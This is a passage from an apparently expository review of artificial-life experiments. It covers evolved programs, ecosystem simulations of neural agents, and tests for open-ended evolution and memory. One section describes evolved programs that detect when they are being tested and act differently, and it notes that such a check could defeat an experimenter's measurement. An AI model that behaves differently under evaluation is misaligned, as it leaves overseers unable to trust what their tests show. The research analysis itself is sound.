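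More programs did not make up for isolation. The researchers gave each polynomial its own population of all 524,288 programs, 32 times as many as a single niche holds. Across the 32 polynomials, these populations solved at most 15 of the easiest. Partial credit for numerically close answers didn't help either. A nearly correct answer is evidently a poor sign that the program itself is nearly correct, much as the maze robot could be close to the exit and still be stuck.

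Useful steps came from other polynomials instead. Cicala and colleagues recorded the last solved niche from which each lineage had received material, and found that certain easier tasks regularly came before certain harder ones. This doesn't prove that the code for a solution came from the recorded niche, because a lineage may pass through a niche and later solve its own task in an unrelated way. So they tested the sequence directly by giving the whole population one polynomial at a time, either in an order that looks natural to a person (n, n², n³ and so on) or in an order taken from the recorded lineages (2n, n² + n, 2n² + n and so on). The second order worked markedly better on quadratic and cubic tasks.

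One pair of evolved programs suggests why the natural-looking order is a poor guide. In a version of the system with built-in copying, a program for n² + n added n to a total n + 1 times. A program for n² did the same and then subtracted n, so it took an extra step even though n² looks simpler on paper.

The experimenters still chose all 32 polynomials and rewarded every one, as Lenski and colleagues did with Avida's logic functions. Evolution supplied the route from one polynomial to the next, which is useful, but this depended on the rewarded tasks happening to include good intermediate steps.

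Cicala and colleagues also used the version with built-in copying to measure how much less often programs solved tasks when they had to reproduce by their own code. In that version, whenever two programs interacted, the simulator replaced the second with an exact copy of the first. They ran each version 2,000 times, and both solved the linear tasks in most runs. On quadratic tasks, the version with built-in copying succeeded in more than 96% of runs on average, compared with about 50 to 60% when copying had to evolve. On cubic tasks, the figures were 21 to 31% and 4 to 7%.

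Built-in copying is error-free and leaves all 32 bytes for arithmetic. With it, three bytes are enough to compute n + 1, while a program that also copied itself used nine. Populations that had to evolve copying reached the same solutions by more varied routes, but did not solve more problems. Raising the mutation rate in populations with built-in copying did not reproduce this variety. Requiring organisms to evolve reproduction makes it harder for them to evolve other abilities, at least when they have so little space.

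### Telling the test from ordinary interaction

As the researchers raised the penalty for running time, programs ran for fewer steps during the test, mostly because they stopped as soon as they had the answer. But the same code also runs during interaction, where a program that stops too early may fail to copy itself.

Some programs evolved a way around this by checking register D and halting early only if it wasn't zero. During the test, D holds the input, which is zero only one time in 16, but during interaction the simulator always sets D to zero. These programs were a minority at every level of the charge, but became more common as it rose.

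Other programs skipped the copying step during the test, when the simulator discards whatever a program writes into its partner's space. This saved between 32 and 46 steps. Two examples did this by exploiting the variable length of Z80 instructions, which means the same bytes can have different meanings depending on where the processor starts reading. When D was not zero, the processor read the two bytes of the copy instruction, LDIR, as part of an address in a longer instruction and copied nothing. When D was zero, the program jumped into the middle of the longer instruction, and the same two bytes copied the whole program.

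This passes the test for context-dependent behaviour. Cicala and colleagues ran the programs in two conditions that differed only in the value of D, so nothing else could have caused the difference in halting. The ability is small, because D is available when the program needs it, so the program doesn't have to remember anything and can use D with one conditional jump. Nobody rewarded programs for telling the two conditions apart, but doing so was an advantage because running longer was a disadvantage in one condition and copying was useful only in the other.

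A program that detects the test and changes its behaviour still has to calculate the polynomial correctly to pass, and the penalty on running time was there to favour short calculations, so this isn't cheating. Its different behaviour outside the test doesn't conceal a failure either, because nothing there uses the polynomial and the researchers deliberately let programs run without penalty during interaction. If they had wanted programs to use little running time everywhere but had measured it only during the test, the same check on register D would have defeated their purpose.

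## Simulated ecosystems of neural-network agents without rewards

Programs in a random soup have access to almost nothing except each other's bytes. In another line of research, each agent has a simulated body, a few senses and a neural network, and a population of agents lives in a landscape with food. The network is the agent's policy, the rule that turns what it senses into what it does. Because the designer supplies neurons and a way to reproduce, evolution only has to find useful networks.

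### Polyworld

Much of this work follows Polyworld, an early model that Larry Yaeger introduced in 1994. Each agent sees a row of pixels showing the scene in front of it, and its network controls seven actions, including moving, eating, mating and attacking. The agent's genome determines how many groups of neurons it has, how densely they connect, and how quickly the connections change during its life. These changes follow a Hebbian rule, which adjusts the strength of each connection based on the activity of the two neurons it joins.

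Early versions did use a fitness formula to decide which agents to remove when the population grew too large and which to breed when it grew too small. Yaeger and colleagues dropped the formula before their experiments comparing selection with random drift. Instead, they made every action use more energy as the world filled up and less as it emptied, and sometimes extended lifespans when few agents were left.

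In those experiments, neural complexity under selection stopped rising after about 4,000 time steps. Yaeger (2009), in *How evolution guides complexity*, links this plateau to the agents' behavior. Food grew in two patches, 80% at one end of the world and 20% at the other. By about step 4,000, the agents were divided between the patches in nearly the same proportions as the food, and this distribution hardly changed after step 7,000. An agent could do well by staying in a patch and eating and mating often, which left little for a more elaborate brain to improve. Yaeger had removed the energy penalty for neurons and connections, so that penalty doesn't explain the plateau.

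Williams (2019), in *Neural Correlates of Adaptive Behavior*, measured several properties of Polyworld's neural networks, including whether they formed tight clusters joined by shortcuts and how effectively they processed information. As the agents evolved a successful way of surviving, these properties increased significantly more than under random drift, and they increased further in more difficult environments. The plateau therefore seems to be due more to an easy world than to a general limit on what selection can produce.

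Earlier Polyworld runs, from 2006, also provide a hint about learning. The rate at which connections changed during an agent's life rose over the generations, along with neural complexity. But these runs weren't compared with runs without selection, so the increase could have been drift. Faster-changing connections also don't necessarily make an agent better at anything.

### Water, energy and biomass

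Yaeger's experiments held at most 300 agents. *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments* (Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues, 2025), a study led from Harvard University, reports populations of more than 60,000 on grids of up to 1,024 by 1,024 cells. The researchers studied which behaviours evolve without a reward, and how this depends on the size of the world and the agents' senses.

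Agents need three resources, which follow different rules:

- **Water** collects in low places. Every action uses a little, which returns to the landscape and flows downhill.
- **Energy** grows slowly on biomass that is lying free. Every action destroys some.
- **Biomass** is the material of the agents' bodies. Its total amount never changes, and it stays where it is until an agent eats it.

An agent needs a fixed amount of biomass to exist, so it has to collect extra before it can have a child. Its health falls quickly if it runs out of a critical resource, and old age causes increasing damage. When an agent dies, everything it was carrying drops onto its cell.

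At each step, an agent can rest, turn left or right, move forward, eat one of the three resources, attack or reproduce. One sensor detects the agent's age, health and stores, and another detects the resources in its cell. Depending on the experiment, the agent may also have a compass and a view of the surrounding seven-by-seven block of cells.

The networks have roughly 10,000 to 25,000 numerical parameters, called weights. The weights start out random and never change during an agent's life. A child receives a copy of its parent's network with a little random noise added to every weight, and this noise is the only source of new behaviour. The simulator does not score agents or define any tasks, so selection comes from survival pressure alone.

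### How dead agents created an opportunity

The clearest result comes from a terrain called Beach, where agents live in the sea and can wander onto dry land. In the first version of the study, from October 2025, Bejjani and colleagues describe a typical run in a world of 256 by 256 cells, with agents that had no compasses. By step 5,000, every agent that had started on land had died of thirst, while those in the water were feeding on the biomass there and multiplying. Some of these then wandered ashore, failed to find their way back, and died.

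Each death moved some biomass from the sea to the land. By step 50,000, the amount on land had nearly doubled, and the population was shrinking because the sea no longer held enough for new bodies. Almost all the biomass was on land by step 125,000, and the last agent died around step 185,000.

The same process created a large store of food for any agent that could walk inland, eat and return to drink. In a typical run with compasses, some agents first drifted into the corners, where they were relatively safe. Around step 150,000, some began to travel back and forth between the water and the land, which Bejjani and colleagues call mining. The miners had cleared the beach by step 200,000, and the population survived to the end of the run at step 2,000,000.

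The agents' failures determined where and when the inland food appeared. Nobody placed it there or rewarded agents for fetching it. However, the store could not have built up if the designers had not decided that biomass would neither decay nor wash back into the sea. In a larger world, biomass later collected again at the ends of the beach, and groups of agents started mining there too.

Such a trip doesn't require memory. An agent can sense how much water it is carrying, so it could head inland when it has plenty and towards the sea when it runs low. If miners follow such a rule, they pass the test for context-dependent behaviour, because they respond differently to the same place depending on their supplies. Bejjani and colleagues identified mining from recordings of the runs and from falls of at least 10% in the free biomass on land, but this evidence doesn't show the exact rule. A more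 direct test would be to change one agent's water level or reverse its compass and watch where it goes.

### The effects of terrain and world size

Bejjani and colleagues ran most conditions four times with different random numbers. The table shows how many of the four runs produced mining and how many ended in extinction. Some runs count in both totals because the population mined and later died out.

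| Terrain and grid size | With compass: mined | With compass: extinct | No compass: mined | No compass: extinct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beach, 1,024 × 1,024 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Beach, 512 × 512 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Beach, 256 × 256 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Beach, 128 × 128 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Beach, 64 × 64 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| Island, 512 × 512 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Isthmus, 512 × 512 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
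| Channel, 512 × 512 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Lake, 512 × 512 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The compass made the largest difference, but its value depended on the terrain. On an island or an isthmus, walking straight east or west always leads back to water. Around a lake or beside a channel, the right direction depends on which side the agent is on, which it can't learn from the compass. Bejjani and colleagues explain the extra extinctions in those two terrains this way. If they are right, memory would be useful there, because an agent that remembered which way it had left the water could turn around.

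The counts also don't show how well agents mined. On the island, populations without compasses mined in three runs but removed an average of only 39% of the biomass on land. Populations with compasses removed 95% and started mining in about half the time.

Four runs per condition are too few to estimate how often a behaviour evolves, so a revised version of the study includes 192 Beach runs in worlds of two sizes, 128 by 128 and 512 by 512 cells. At any given time, a surviving population in the larger world was about one twenty-fifth as likely to go extinct as one in the smaller world. The rate at which mining appeared was about six times higher in the larger world than in the smaller one, and about 35 times higher with a compass than without one. The effects of size and compass on the beach are well supported, but the comparisons between terrains still depend on four runs each.

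According to the abstract, some behaviours appear "only in sufficiently large environments and populations". This is too strong for mining with a compass, which emerged in half the runs in the smallest world, though it emerged much more reliably in larger worlds.

Bejjani and colleagues tested whether a large world behaves like the average of many small ones. They compared four worlds of 512 by 512 cells, 16 of 256 by 256, and 64 of 128 by 128, keeping the total area and total number of starting agents the same for each size. When agents had compasses, mining appeared in all four of the largest worlds and in 15 of the 16 medium ones, but it was unreliable in the smallest, where many populations died out. The researchers concluded that world size changes the ecological dynamics.

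This rules out the idea that a large world is just a set of separate small ones, but the reason may be simple. A world of 512 by 512 cells contains sixteen patches of 128 by 128, and agents can walk between them. If each patch had only a 20% chance of producing miners, at least one of the sixteen would do so 97% of the time, and the miners' descendants could spread to the rest. In separate worlds, the other fifteen populations would not benefit. Bejjani and colleagues mention related effects, including the greater number of mutations in a large population and the time a successful mutant takes to cross a large world, which preserves variety.

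How reliably a population mines depends on how many agents the world can support, not on how many it starts with. In a 256 by 256 world, populations that began with 128 agents mined as reliably as those that began with 8,192, because all of them approached a similar size within 50,000 steps. More initial biomass supported larger populations, which mined more often and died out less often.

The choice of network also mattered less in larger worlds. In the 256 by 256 world, every population with the smallest network went extinct, as did half of those with the largest. In the 512 by 512 world, populations with either network mined consistently. Even on the 512 by 512 beach, however, populations without a compass almost always failed to mine.

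### Vision, foraging and attacks

To study vision, Bejjani and colleagues used an all-ocean world and let agents attack each other. An attack kills every agent in the three-by-three block of cells in front of the attacker, and the attacker can then eat what the dead agents were carrying. All the agents had compasses, but only some populations could see. The table gives averages over four runs.

| Grid size | Population with vision | Population without vision | Kills per attack with vision | Kills per attack without vision |
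| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,024 × 1,024 | 63,198 | 22,788 | 0.73 | 0.24 |
| 512 × 512 | 16,345 | 7,323 | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| 256 × 256 | 4,213 | 2,473 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| 128 × 128 | 1,092 | 848 | 0.78 | 0.85 |

The evidence for visual foraging is strong. In the 512 by 512 world, agents with vision spent 26% of their actions on moving and 53% on eating, while blind agents spent 42% on moving and 40% on eating. Average population also varied much less between runs with vision, from 16,200 to 16,560 across the four runs, compared with 5,448 to 10,354 across those without. Agents that could see only a three-by-three block around themselves behaved much like blind ones, while widening the view from seven by seven to nine by nine made little difference. Seeing further may not help an agent with no memory, because it can't plan a route to distant food.

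The evidence for skilled predation is weaker. Agents that could see caused an average of about 0.75 deaths per attack. Bejjani and colleagues describe this as a successful kill rate of approximately 75%, but one attack can kill several agents, so the figure is not the share of attacks that succeed. In one small world, blind agents averaged more than one death per attack.

The number also depends on how crowded the world is. With 16,345 agents on 262,144 cells, about one cell in sixteen is occupied. If the agents were scattered at random, a block of nine cells would contain 0.56 of them on average, so an unaimed attack would kill about that many. The observed figure for seeing agents is 0.75. For blind agents, the same calculation gives 0.25, and the observed figure is 0.38. Both groups did somewhat better than this rough baseline, but the greater density of the seeing populations could account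 for most of the difference between the two groups.

Bejjani and colleagues acknowledge that clustering makes some of the blind agents' high kill rates hard to interpret. In recordings, blind agents sometimes gathered in one place, where even a random attack is likely to hit another agent. Seeing agents almost never clustered, perhaps because they evolved to avoid each other. In the 512 by 512 world, seeing agents also attacked only a third as often as blind agents. This fits with choosing when to attack, but they may also have had less need to attack.

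When Bejjani and colleagues halved the damage from each attack, so that one attack no longer killed a healthy agent, attacks became considerably less frequent and populations grew. Selection therefore seems to adjust how often agents attack to how much they benefit from it, although there is only limited evidence that they aim their attacks.

### Are these "intelligent behaviors"?

The Kempner Institute, the Harvard centre where much of the team works, presented the study to a wider audience in John (2026), *What Happens When AI Isn’t Trained, But Evolves?*. According to the article, the agents developed "intelligent behaviors" without explicit goals or reward signals. The study itself mostly describes the behaviour as complex, and names long-range resource gathering, visual foraging and predation. But its conclusion goes further and suggests that ecological pressures "may provide a natural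 pathway" to increasingly intelligent agents.

Whether the article's phrase is right depends on how intelligence is defined. Williams, working on Polyworld, equates intelligence with adaptive behaviour, which includes any action that supports survival. Mining is intelligent under this definition, but so is the Sitters' habit of staying still to save energy, so the term is a poor guide to what an agent can do.

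The agents cannot have two mind-like traits, memory and learning, because their networks store nothing from one step to the next and their weights are fixed at birth. Aaron Walsman, who led the study, told John that "the only way an agent changes is through mutation". Strictly, this describes a lineage, since individual agents never change. The miners probably show context-dependent behaviour. The experiments did not test whether an agent could solve a problem that its ancestors had never faced.

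The designers also gave the agents their sensors, a compass and a field of view, so the agents evolved only ways to use them. Other researchers have let eyes themselves evolve. The study is therefore good evidence that survival pressure alone can produce useful behaviour from available information, but much weaker evidence about how the ability to gather or store information arises.

### JaxLife: machines, messages and memory

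An earlier project, *JaxLife* (Lu, Beukman and colleagues, 2024), gave agents far more to work with. It focused on culture, the accumulation of knowledge and technology across generations, which some anthropologists see as the main source of human intelligence. *JaxLife* assumed that agents could develop higher reasoning without first evolving bodies or basic perception, so it left out most of the physics and added programmable machines.

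JaxLife's agents need energy, which they get by eating from the land. They can reproduce when they have enough energy, and their children inherit slightly altered networks. No score determines which agents reproduce. Agents can also make land more fertile and send messages to their neighbours. Their networks are recurrent, which means they carry information from one step to the next. An agent can therefore respond differently to the same observation depending on what happened before.

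The machines are robots that use no energy and act several times for each step an agent takes. Each has a small memory and a program, which changes whenever an agent or another robot sends it a message. To show what such robots could do, the researchers built some by hand that crossed the map making it fertile, some that patrolled back and forth, some that carried agents, and a chain that passed a signal across the world.

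They also proved that the robots can carry out any computation if the world is infinitely large. Their proof uses a row of robots that follows Rule 110, a rule for updating a row of zeros and ones that other researchers had already shown could do the same. As with the machine instructions in Tierra, the proof shows that a suitable program could exist, but it doesn't show that evolution would find one.

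The behaviour that evolved was much simpler. In a run with 128 agents and 32 robots, agents formed diagonal stripes of food-producing land and travelled along them. The robots moved along the same stripes and helped make them fertile. Energy use rose sharply while the stripes lasted, then fell when they collapsed. Lu and colleagues describe these patterns as rudimentary agriculture and tool use.

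The interaction between agents and robots was useful, but it didn't require agents to understand the robots or choose programs for them. Any message reprograms a robot, so agents that sent suitable messages by chance could have left more descendants. The improvement was also temporary, whereas culture in the intended sense would preserve an advance long enough for later generations to build on it.

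The evidence for communication is similarly limited. Lu and colleagues calculated how much an agent's actions would change if the messages it received changed slightly. This sensitivity gradually increased in most settings, but stayed near zero with 256 agents. It shows that messages could affect behaviour, but they might carry no useful information, and random mutations can make a network more sensitive to an input even if the agent doesn't benefit. Switching off messages, which Lu and colleagues suggest as future work, would show whether agents depended on them. A control like Polyworld's lockstep mode would show whether selection had increased the sensitivity.

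JaxLife also allowed memory to evolve, but the reported stripes and energy use don't show whether agents relied on it. Language, mathematics and lasting culture didn't emerge, though Lu and colleagues hoped they would in later versions. They ran the simulation for about 65,000 steps with at most 256 agents, and note that results can vary greatly with the initial conditions. The absence of these traits is therefore weak evidence that such a world couldn't produce them.

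### Larger worlds in 2026

In March 2026, John reported that the Harvard team was working to spread a single world across several processors so agents could move and interact over larger areas and longer periods. Walsman hopes behaviour comparable to that of octopuses or birds might eventually appear, but says it is not yet known whether this would take an enormous world or a small, well-designed one.

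These simulations could use much more computation. A network in the largest vision runs has 22,529 parameters, and each parameter takes about two operations each time it is used. With 63,000 agents over 1.7 million steps, the networks in a run performed about 5 × 10¹⁵ operations in total, roughly 25 orders of magnitude fewer than Cotra's estimate for the nervous systems of evolving animals.

But adding space and time would not give these agents memory. It also may not keep complexity rising, since complexity levelled off in every lasting run of Genesis, the 2026 platform that selects agents on three criteria. A more informative next experiment might combine the Harvard world with JaxLife's recurrent networks. Agents beside a channel or a lake would then have a reason to remember the way back to water, and their networks could store that information. If erasing it made the agents lose their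 way, they would have evolved a useful memory without being rewarded for it.

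## Does novelty keep coming? Measurements of long runs

Any simulation that mutates genomes will keep producing new ones, so a longer run always produces more novelty. Much of this novelty means little, because genomes drift apart by chance even when selection has no effect, and they can become longer or more complex without doing anything new. Researchers therefore need a way to count only the novelty that selection preserves.

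### Evolutionary activity statistics

Bedau and Packard proposed a way to do this in 1992, and Bedau, Snyder and Packard (1998), in *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics*, developed it into a test. The researcher first decides what to count as a component, for example a gene, a whole genome or a species. Each component i has a counter, aᵢ, which goes up by one for every time step in which the component exists. Useful components tend to last, so a high count suggests that selection has kept them. At any moment, the researcher can then calculate:

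- diversity, D, which is the number of components present
- total activity, A = Σ aᵢ, which adds up the counters of all components present
- mean activity, A / D
- new activity, (1/D) Σ aᵢ, which includes only components whose counters lie in a narrow band, high enough to suggest usefulness but low enough to be recent.

To find out how long components last by luck, researchers run a neutral shadow. Like Polyworld's lockstep mode, it keeps the real run's timing of births and deaths but picks parents and victims at random. Here is an invented example with five genes:

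| | Real population, step 100 | Shadow, step 100 | Real population, step 200 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Counters | 90, 60, 25, 3, 2 | 12, 8, 5, 3, 2 | 190, 160, 25, 3, 2 |
| Diversity | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Total activity | 180 | 30 | 380 |
| Mean activity | 36 | 6 | 76 |
| Median activity | 25 | 5 | 25 |
| New activity (band from 20 to 30) | 5 | 0 | 5 |

No gene in the shadow lasts 20 steps, so a gene that lasts that long in the real population has probably helped its carriers. At step 100, one gene is in the band, which gives a new activity of 25 / 5 = 5. By step 200, the two oldest genes remain and three newer ones have replaced the rest.

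Bedau and colleagues sort systems into three classes. Class 1 systems show no activity beyond what the shadow produces. In class 2, useful new components keep arriving, but diversity and mean activity stay within limits. In class 3, useful components keep arriving and total activity grows without bound, which means it grows at least in proportion to time forever. No finite run can establish this, so researchers usually judge whether the curve seems to be flattening.

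### The fossil record and the first artificial systems

Bedau and colleagues applied the test to Echo, a model by the computer scientist John Holland in which agents fight, trade and mate depending on how their strings of letters match. Echo fell into class 1 or class 2, depending on its settings. They also tested two collections of fossil data, one of 7,111 families from all kingdoms and one of 3,358 families of marine animals. Despite mass extinctions, the number of families grew over roughly the last half billion years, which put the fossil record in class 3. Bedau and colleagues suspected that no existing artificial system would fall into that class.

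The comparison was uneven because the fossil record has no neutral shadow model to serve as a baseline. Bedau and colleagues instead assumed that any family successful enough to leave fossils was well adapted. They also acknowledged that recent fossils are more plentiful than old ones, which exaggerates the growth in diversity.

Researchers went on to test several other artificial systems, including Avida and others like Tierra, but none passed, according to Channon's *Unbounded Evolutionary Dynamics in a System of Agents*. Maley's *Four Steps Toward Open-Ended Evolution* suggests a reason for Tierra's result. The first parasites lived alongside their hosts, but most later innovations drove the previous types extinct instead of opening up unused resources, so they didn't add to the number of types that could coexist.

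Maley also built toy models to see how little it takes to pass. In one, Urmodel 3, "parasites" are strings of 32 bits that spread across a grid of fixed "hosts". A parasite can displace its neighbour if it matches the neighbour's host at least as well. Maley stopped the runs before the grid filled up, reasoning that life on Earth is probably still far from its limits too. He classified the model as unbounded, but conceded that "no one would be satisfied" with it as an example of open-ended evolution.

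Channon rejects the classification because Urmodel 3 had less new activity than its shadow, and Maley had examined only its initial growth. This objection seems right, since Maley had to assume that the model would eventually overtake its shadow. Stout and Spector, in *Validation of evolutionary activity metrics*, later tried and failed to get class 3 results from deliberately unlifelike systems, so such systems pass the test less easily than Maley's models suggest.

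Maley's other criticism is more serious. When hosts and parasites both evolve, the opponents of a successful type soon adapt to target it. Selection can then remove good components faster than chance would, and a measure based on how long components last will miss the adaptation.

### Geb passes the test

Geb is a world of 20 by 20 squares with at most 400 agents. Each agent has a neural network that grows according to rules in its genome. An agent can turn, move forward, kill the agent in front of it or reproduce with that agent. There is no food, score or rewarded task, so selection depends entirely on what agents do to each other.

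In *Passing the ALife test*, Channon counted the growth rules that agents in Geb actually used, grouping rules that differed only in details unlikely to matter. In a typical run of six million time steps, with more than 580 million births, mean activity kept rising far above the shadow's. Diversity could not keep growing in such a small world, but total activity did, which made Geb the first artificial system to pass the test. The exceptions among the 20 runs were two in which the population nearly died out and one in which agents stopped reproducing.

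Channon then found two flaws in the test. First, a single gene that never disappears is enough to raise the mean forever. In the invented example, mean activity doubles between steps 100 and 200 because two old genes survive, while the median stays at 25. Second, the shadow is a poor control in a long run, because after millions of steps its genomes have little in common with the real ones. When Channon used the median with the original shadow, Geb no longer clearly passed.

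The revised test copies the real population into the shadow every 1,000 steps. A component gains a point if it then survives in the real population but not in the shadow, and loses one if the reverse happens. A useless component should gain and lose points equally often. No component in any run fell as low as −30, so Channon treated a score of +30 as evidence of usefulness. In a typical run from a new set of 20, median activity kept growing and useful components kept appearing. Five runs failed, again because populations nearly died out or stopped reproducing.

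This is much better evidence than the original pass, but the median doesn't fully solve the problem. Dolson, Vostinar and colleagues point out in *The MODES Toolbox* (2018) that if selection preserves just over half the components unchanged, median activity will rise forever, even if the rest of the population behaves like an ordinary class 2 system.

### MODES: change, novelty, complexity and diversity

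Dolson and colleagues think open-endedness is a matter of degree, so their toolbox measures several aspects of it separately. It replaces the shadow with a simpler filter, which keeps only genomes that still have descendants a set number of generations later. It also reduces each genome to its informative sites, the positions where a blank instruction would alter fitness. The four measures are:

- change, the number of these genomes that were not present at the previous time point
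- novelty, the number that were not present at any earlier time point
- complexity, the largest number of informative sites in any one genome
- diversity, calculated as the Shannon entropy −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of the population with genome i.

The entropy depends on how evenly the population is divided among genomes. Four equally common genomes give 2 bits, while one genome with 97% of the population and three with 1% each give about 0.24 bits.

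Separating change from novelty is useful because a population can keep changing by returning to old solutions. Dolson and colleagues saw this when they evolved bit strings under a fitness function that penalised similarity to others. The populations changed more than in the standard version but showed no significant increase in novelty by the end. The experiment also shows that the basic approach works outside Avida, despite the criticism that some of the measures make sense only there.

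They also ran Avida with and without its nine rewarded logic functions, in 30 populations at each of three sizes. Without the rewards, complexity rose quickly, then fell and levelled off as programs became more efficient at copying themselves. With the rewards, complexity was still rising at the end of the runs. Novelty declined slowly, probably because beneficial mutations became harder to find.

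In the unrewarded world, where survival pressure acted alone, selection favoured simpler programs once they could copy themselves well. However, programs there had almost nothing to do except copy themselves, so the result may not apply to worlds that offer more to do.

### The Tree of Life Simulation

de Pinho and Sinapayen (2026), in *A speciation simulation that partly passes open-endedness tests*, applied Channon's revised procedure to a world of agents that eat each other. Agents with random traits appear in the middle of a grid until some manage to reproduce and found lasting lineages. Their inherited traits include speed, lifespan, energy storage and sensors for detecting prey. No score or rewarded task determines which agents reproduce.

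De Pinho and Sinapayen counted each trait value, such as a speed of 3, as a gene, and ran the world 20 times for two million steps each. Before any correction for chance, total activity seemed to grow without bound in eight runs, levelled off in four and was unclear in the other eight. When they corrected for chance by comparing the runs with a regularly reset shadow, none showed unbounded growth. New activity was almost always zero, and the corrected total and median fell below zero.

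The eight partial passes are weak evidence of open-endedness. The counter for a speed of 3 goes up whenever any agent has that speed, whether or not the speed helps the agent. De Pinho and Sinapayen also judged the curves by eye, a limitation they acknowledge. Dolson and colleagues had recommended fitting mathematical models to the data instead.

The negative scores are harder to interpret. De Pinho and Sinapayen suggest that random selection in the shadow keeps more genes than real selection does. Another possible reason follows from Maley's criticism. A predator detects prey whose trait value is within 5 of its sensor's setting, so a common value could become a liability as predators adapt to it. Selection would then remove successful values quickly, and the test would miss an arms race. Counting species instead of trait values, which de Pinho and Sinapayen propose for future work, might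 help show whether this is happening.

### Hash Chemistry

Agents in the Tree of Life Simulation always have the same kinds of trait, however long they evolve. *Hash Chemistry* (Horiguchi and Sayama, 2026) reviews a family of models that avoids this limit by letting organisms be groups of any size. With 1,000 types of particle, there are 1,000 possible groups of one, 500,500 groups of two and about 167 million groups of three. Horiguchi and Sayama call this expansion a "cardinality leap".

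A hash function, which turns any input into a repeatable but essentially arbitrary number, gives each group a score. In the latest version, organisms are connected patterns of cells on a grid. The program picks two patterns and replaces the lower-scoring one with a copy of the other, with some cells dying or mutating. There are so many possible large patterns that some are likely to outscore any smaller one, so selection can keep raising scores as patterns grow.

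The original model was slow to run, and its organisms stopped growing. A version without space produced continuing growth but little diversity. The latest version combines growth, diversity and competition for space. Patterns grew larger when they could compete only within a limited distance. Variety was greatest when a pattern's score depended on its opponent in about 40% of contests. When the score always depended on the opponent, patterns stayed small because selection had no consistent ranking to act on.

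On much larger grids, patterns sometimes began to grow uncontrollably, partly because the program picks competitors by choosing occupied cells at random. A pattern of 50 cells therefore enters ten times as many contests as one of five and has more chances to copy itself. Patterns can grow larger because of this sampling rule without becoming better at anything.

Even apart from this effect, a score helps decide every contest in Hash Chemistry, so survival pressure isn't acting alone. The score doesn't fully determine success, though, since average scores rise and then fall as patterns crowd together and interfere with each other. The patterns also have no senses and choose no actions, so their growth provides no evidence about mind-like traits.

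### A million generations in Genesis

In Genesis, the platform that picks survivors on three criteria, complexity levelled off between 140 and 155 on Sharma's scale in every run that kept evolving. Sharma suspected that agents needed to change their own environment, as beavers do by building dams. Biologists call this niche construction.

In the next experiment, agents in ten runs could spend energy to release a long-lasting chemical into the surrounding cells. In ten sham runs, spending the same energy released nothing, so any difference between the groups would have to come from the chemical. Each run lasted 50,000 generations. The chemical built up in the real runs, but complexity didn't grow in either group, and the agents' sequences of actions were equally complex in both.

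The sham control is a good design, but the result may not apply to niche construction in general. In *Evolving Self-Organising Agents Without Fitness*, Sharma (2026) lists the agents' sensory inputs as their own energy and two chemicals, neither of which is the one they release. If that list is complete, the agents could not detect the chemical they released. In the Harvard team's world, by contrast, dead agents moved biomass that living agents needed, and populations evolved to fetch it.

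Sharma then gave agents networks that could grow and protected new designs from immediate competition. In one run, networks grew from about 52 nodes to 467 over 5,000 generations. A repeat run that limited networks to 52 nodes soon stagnated, so some of the growth was probably useful. But Sharma could remove 80% of the large network's connections without hurting its performance. Performance collapsed when 90% were removed, which Sharma takes as evidence that processing is spread across the whole network. It seems at least as likely that many of the connections were unnecessary.

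### What Geb's agents could do

Among the systems here that evolve under survival pressure alone, Geb has the best result on these tests, but the behaviour Channon could identify was simple. In every run, agents of the first dominant species turned in circles while trying to kill and reproduce. Each agent's network takes its input from the outputs of nearby agents, so the circling agents kept each other active. They usually mated with an agent just before killing it, which placed the offspring on the far side of the victim, out of the killer's way.

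Other agents, which Channon calls rebels, then evolved to turn towards a member of the dominant species and hold their direction while attacking. The rebel Channon describes in detail received the same signals the dominant agents used to keep each other active. Responding to these signals is probably context-dependent behaviour. The circling agents may also pass the test for communication, but Channon doesn't report blocking the signals to check.

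Agents couldn't learn by adjusting their connections, because every connection had the same fixed strength. They could have had memory, since their networks had loops that could carry information from one step to the next, but the activity statistics don't show whether they used it. A growth rule's survival counts the same whether the rule helps an agent remember an enemy or just keeps it spinning. A population that evolved an excellent memory and then stopped changing would show no new activity.

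Later agents in Geb were too complicated for Channon to understand, even from their behaviour. They may have evolved new abilities, or only more elaborate ways of circling and attacking. A researcher could test whether they had a useful memory by erasing the activity in their networks partway through a run and seeing whether they fought or reproduced less successfully.

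## Experiments that test for memory, learning, vision and communication

It is hard to tell what Geb's later agents could do, partly because nobody designed their world to reveal it. Other researchers choose a trait and build an environment where organisms without it do worse, which makes success much easier to recognise. But nearly all of these experiments reward a task or select on a score, so few test survival pressure alone.

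### Memory on a trail of food

Grabowski (2009), in *The Evolutionary Origins of Memory Use in Navigation*, gave Avida organisms a path of food to follow. Each organism had a path to itself and could evolve to use instructions for stepping, turning and sensing the contents of its current cell. The experiment rewarded organisms with more processor speed the further they got along the path, and reduced this bonus for steps off it.

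On the simplest paths, the cue for a right turn always meant "turn right", so a fixed reaction was enough. On the harder "cue-once" paths, only the first turn had a cue that gave its direction. Every later turn had a cue that meant "repeat the last turn". This cue was the same whether the path always turned right or always turned left, so an organism had to remember the first turn to choose correctly. On "irregular" paths the direction changed now and then, so the organism also had to overwrite what it had stored.

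Organisms evolved that could do both. Each ability needs only one bit of memory, but the organism has to get that bit from its own experience, so this is a better test than the EQU function in Avida's best-known experiment.

One population evolved a more elaborate memory that nobody had planned. Grabowski and colleagues ran 50 populations on simple paths, some with only right turns and some with only left turns. An organism can't sense the next cell without entering it, so the researchers expected even the best organisms to take one step off the end of the path. This population's organism did so on left-turn paths, but on right-turn paths it turned back at the end without stepping off and lost nothing.

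To find out how the organism navigated, researchers lengthened a right-turn path. The organism turned back at its usual distance, with food still ahead of it, which showed that it was counting steps. Counting worked only on paths like those of its ancestors. On an unfamiliar left-turn path, the organism turned the wrong way at the first corner, and on a long unfamiliar right-turn path, it reached the end but failed to reproduce. Counting earned no direct reward but helped with a rewarded task.

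### Why changing cues favour learning

Learning is useful when the right response changes between lifetimes but stays the same within one. The genome can store a response that never changes, and if the right response changes all the time, what an organism just learned is already out of date.

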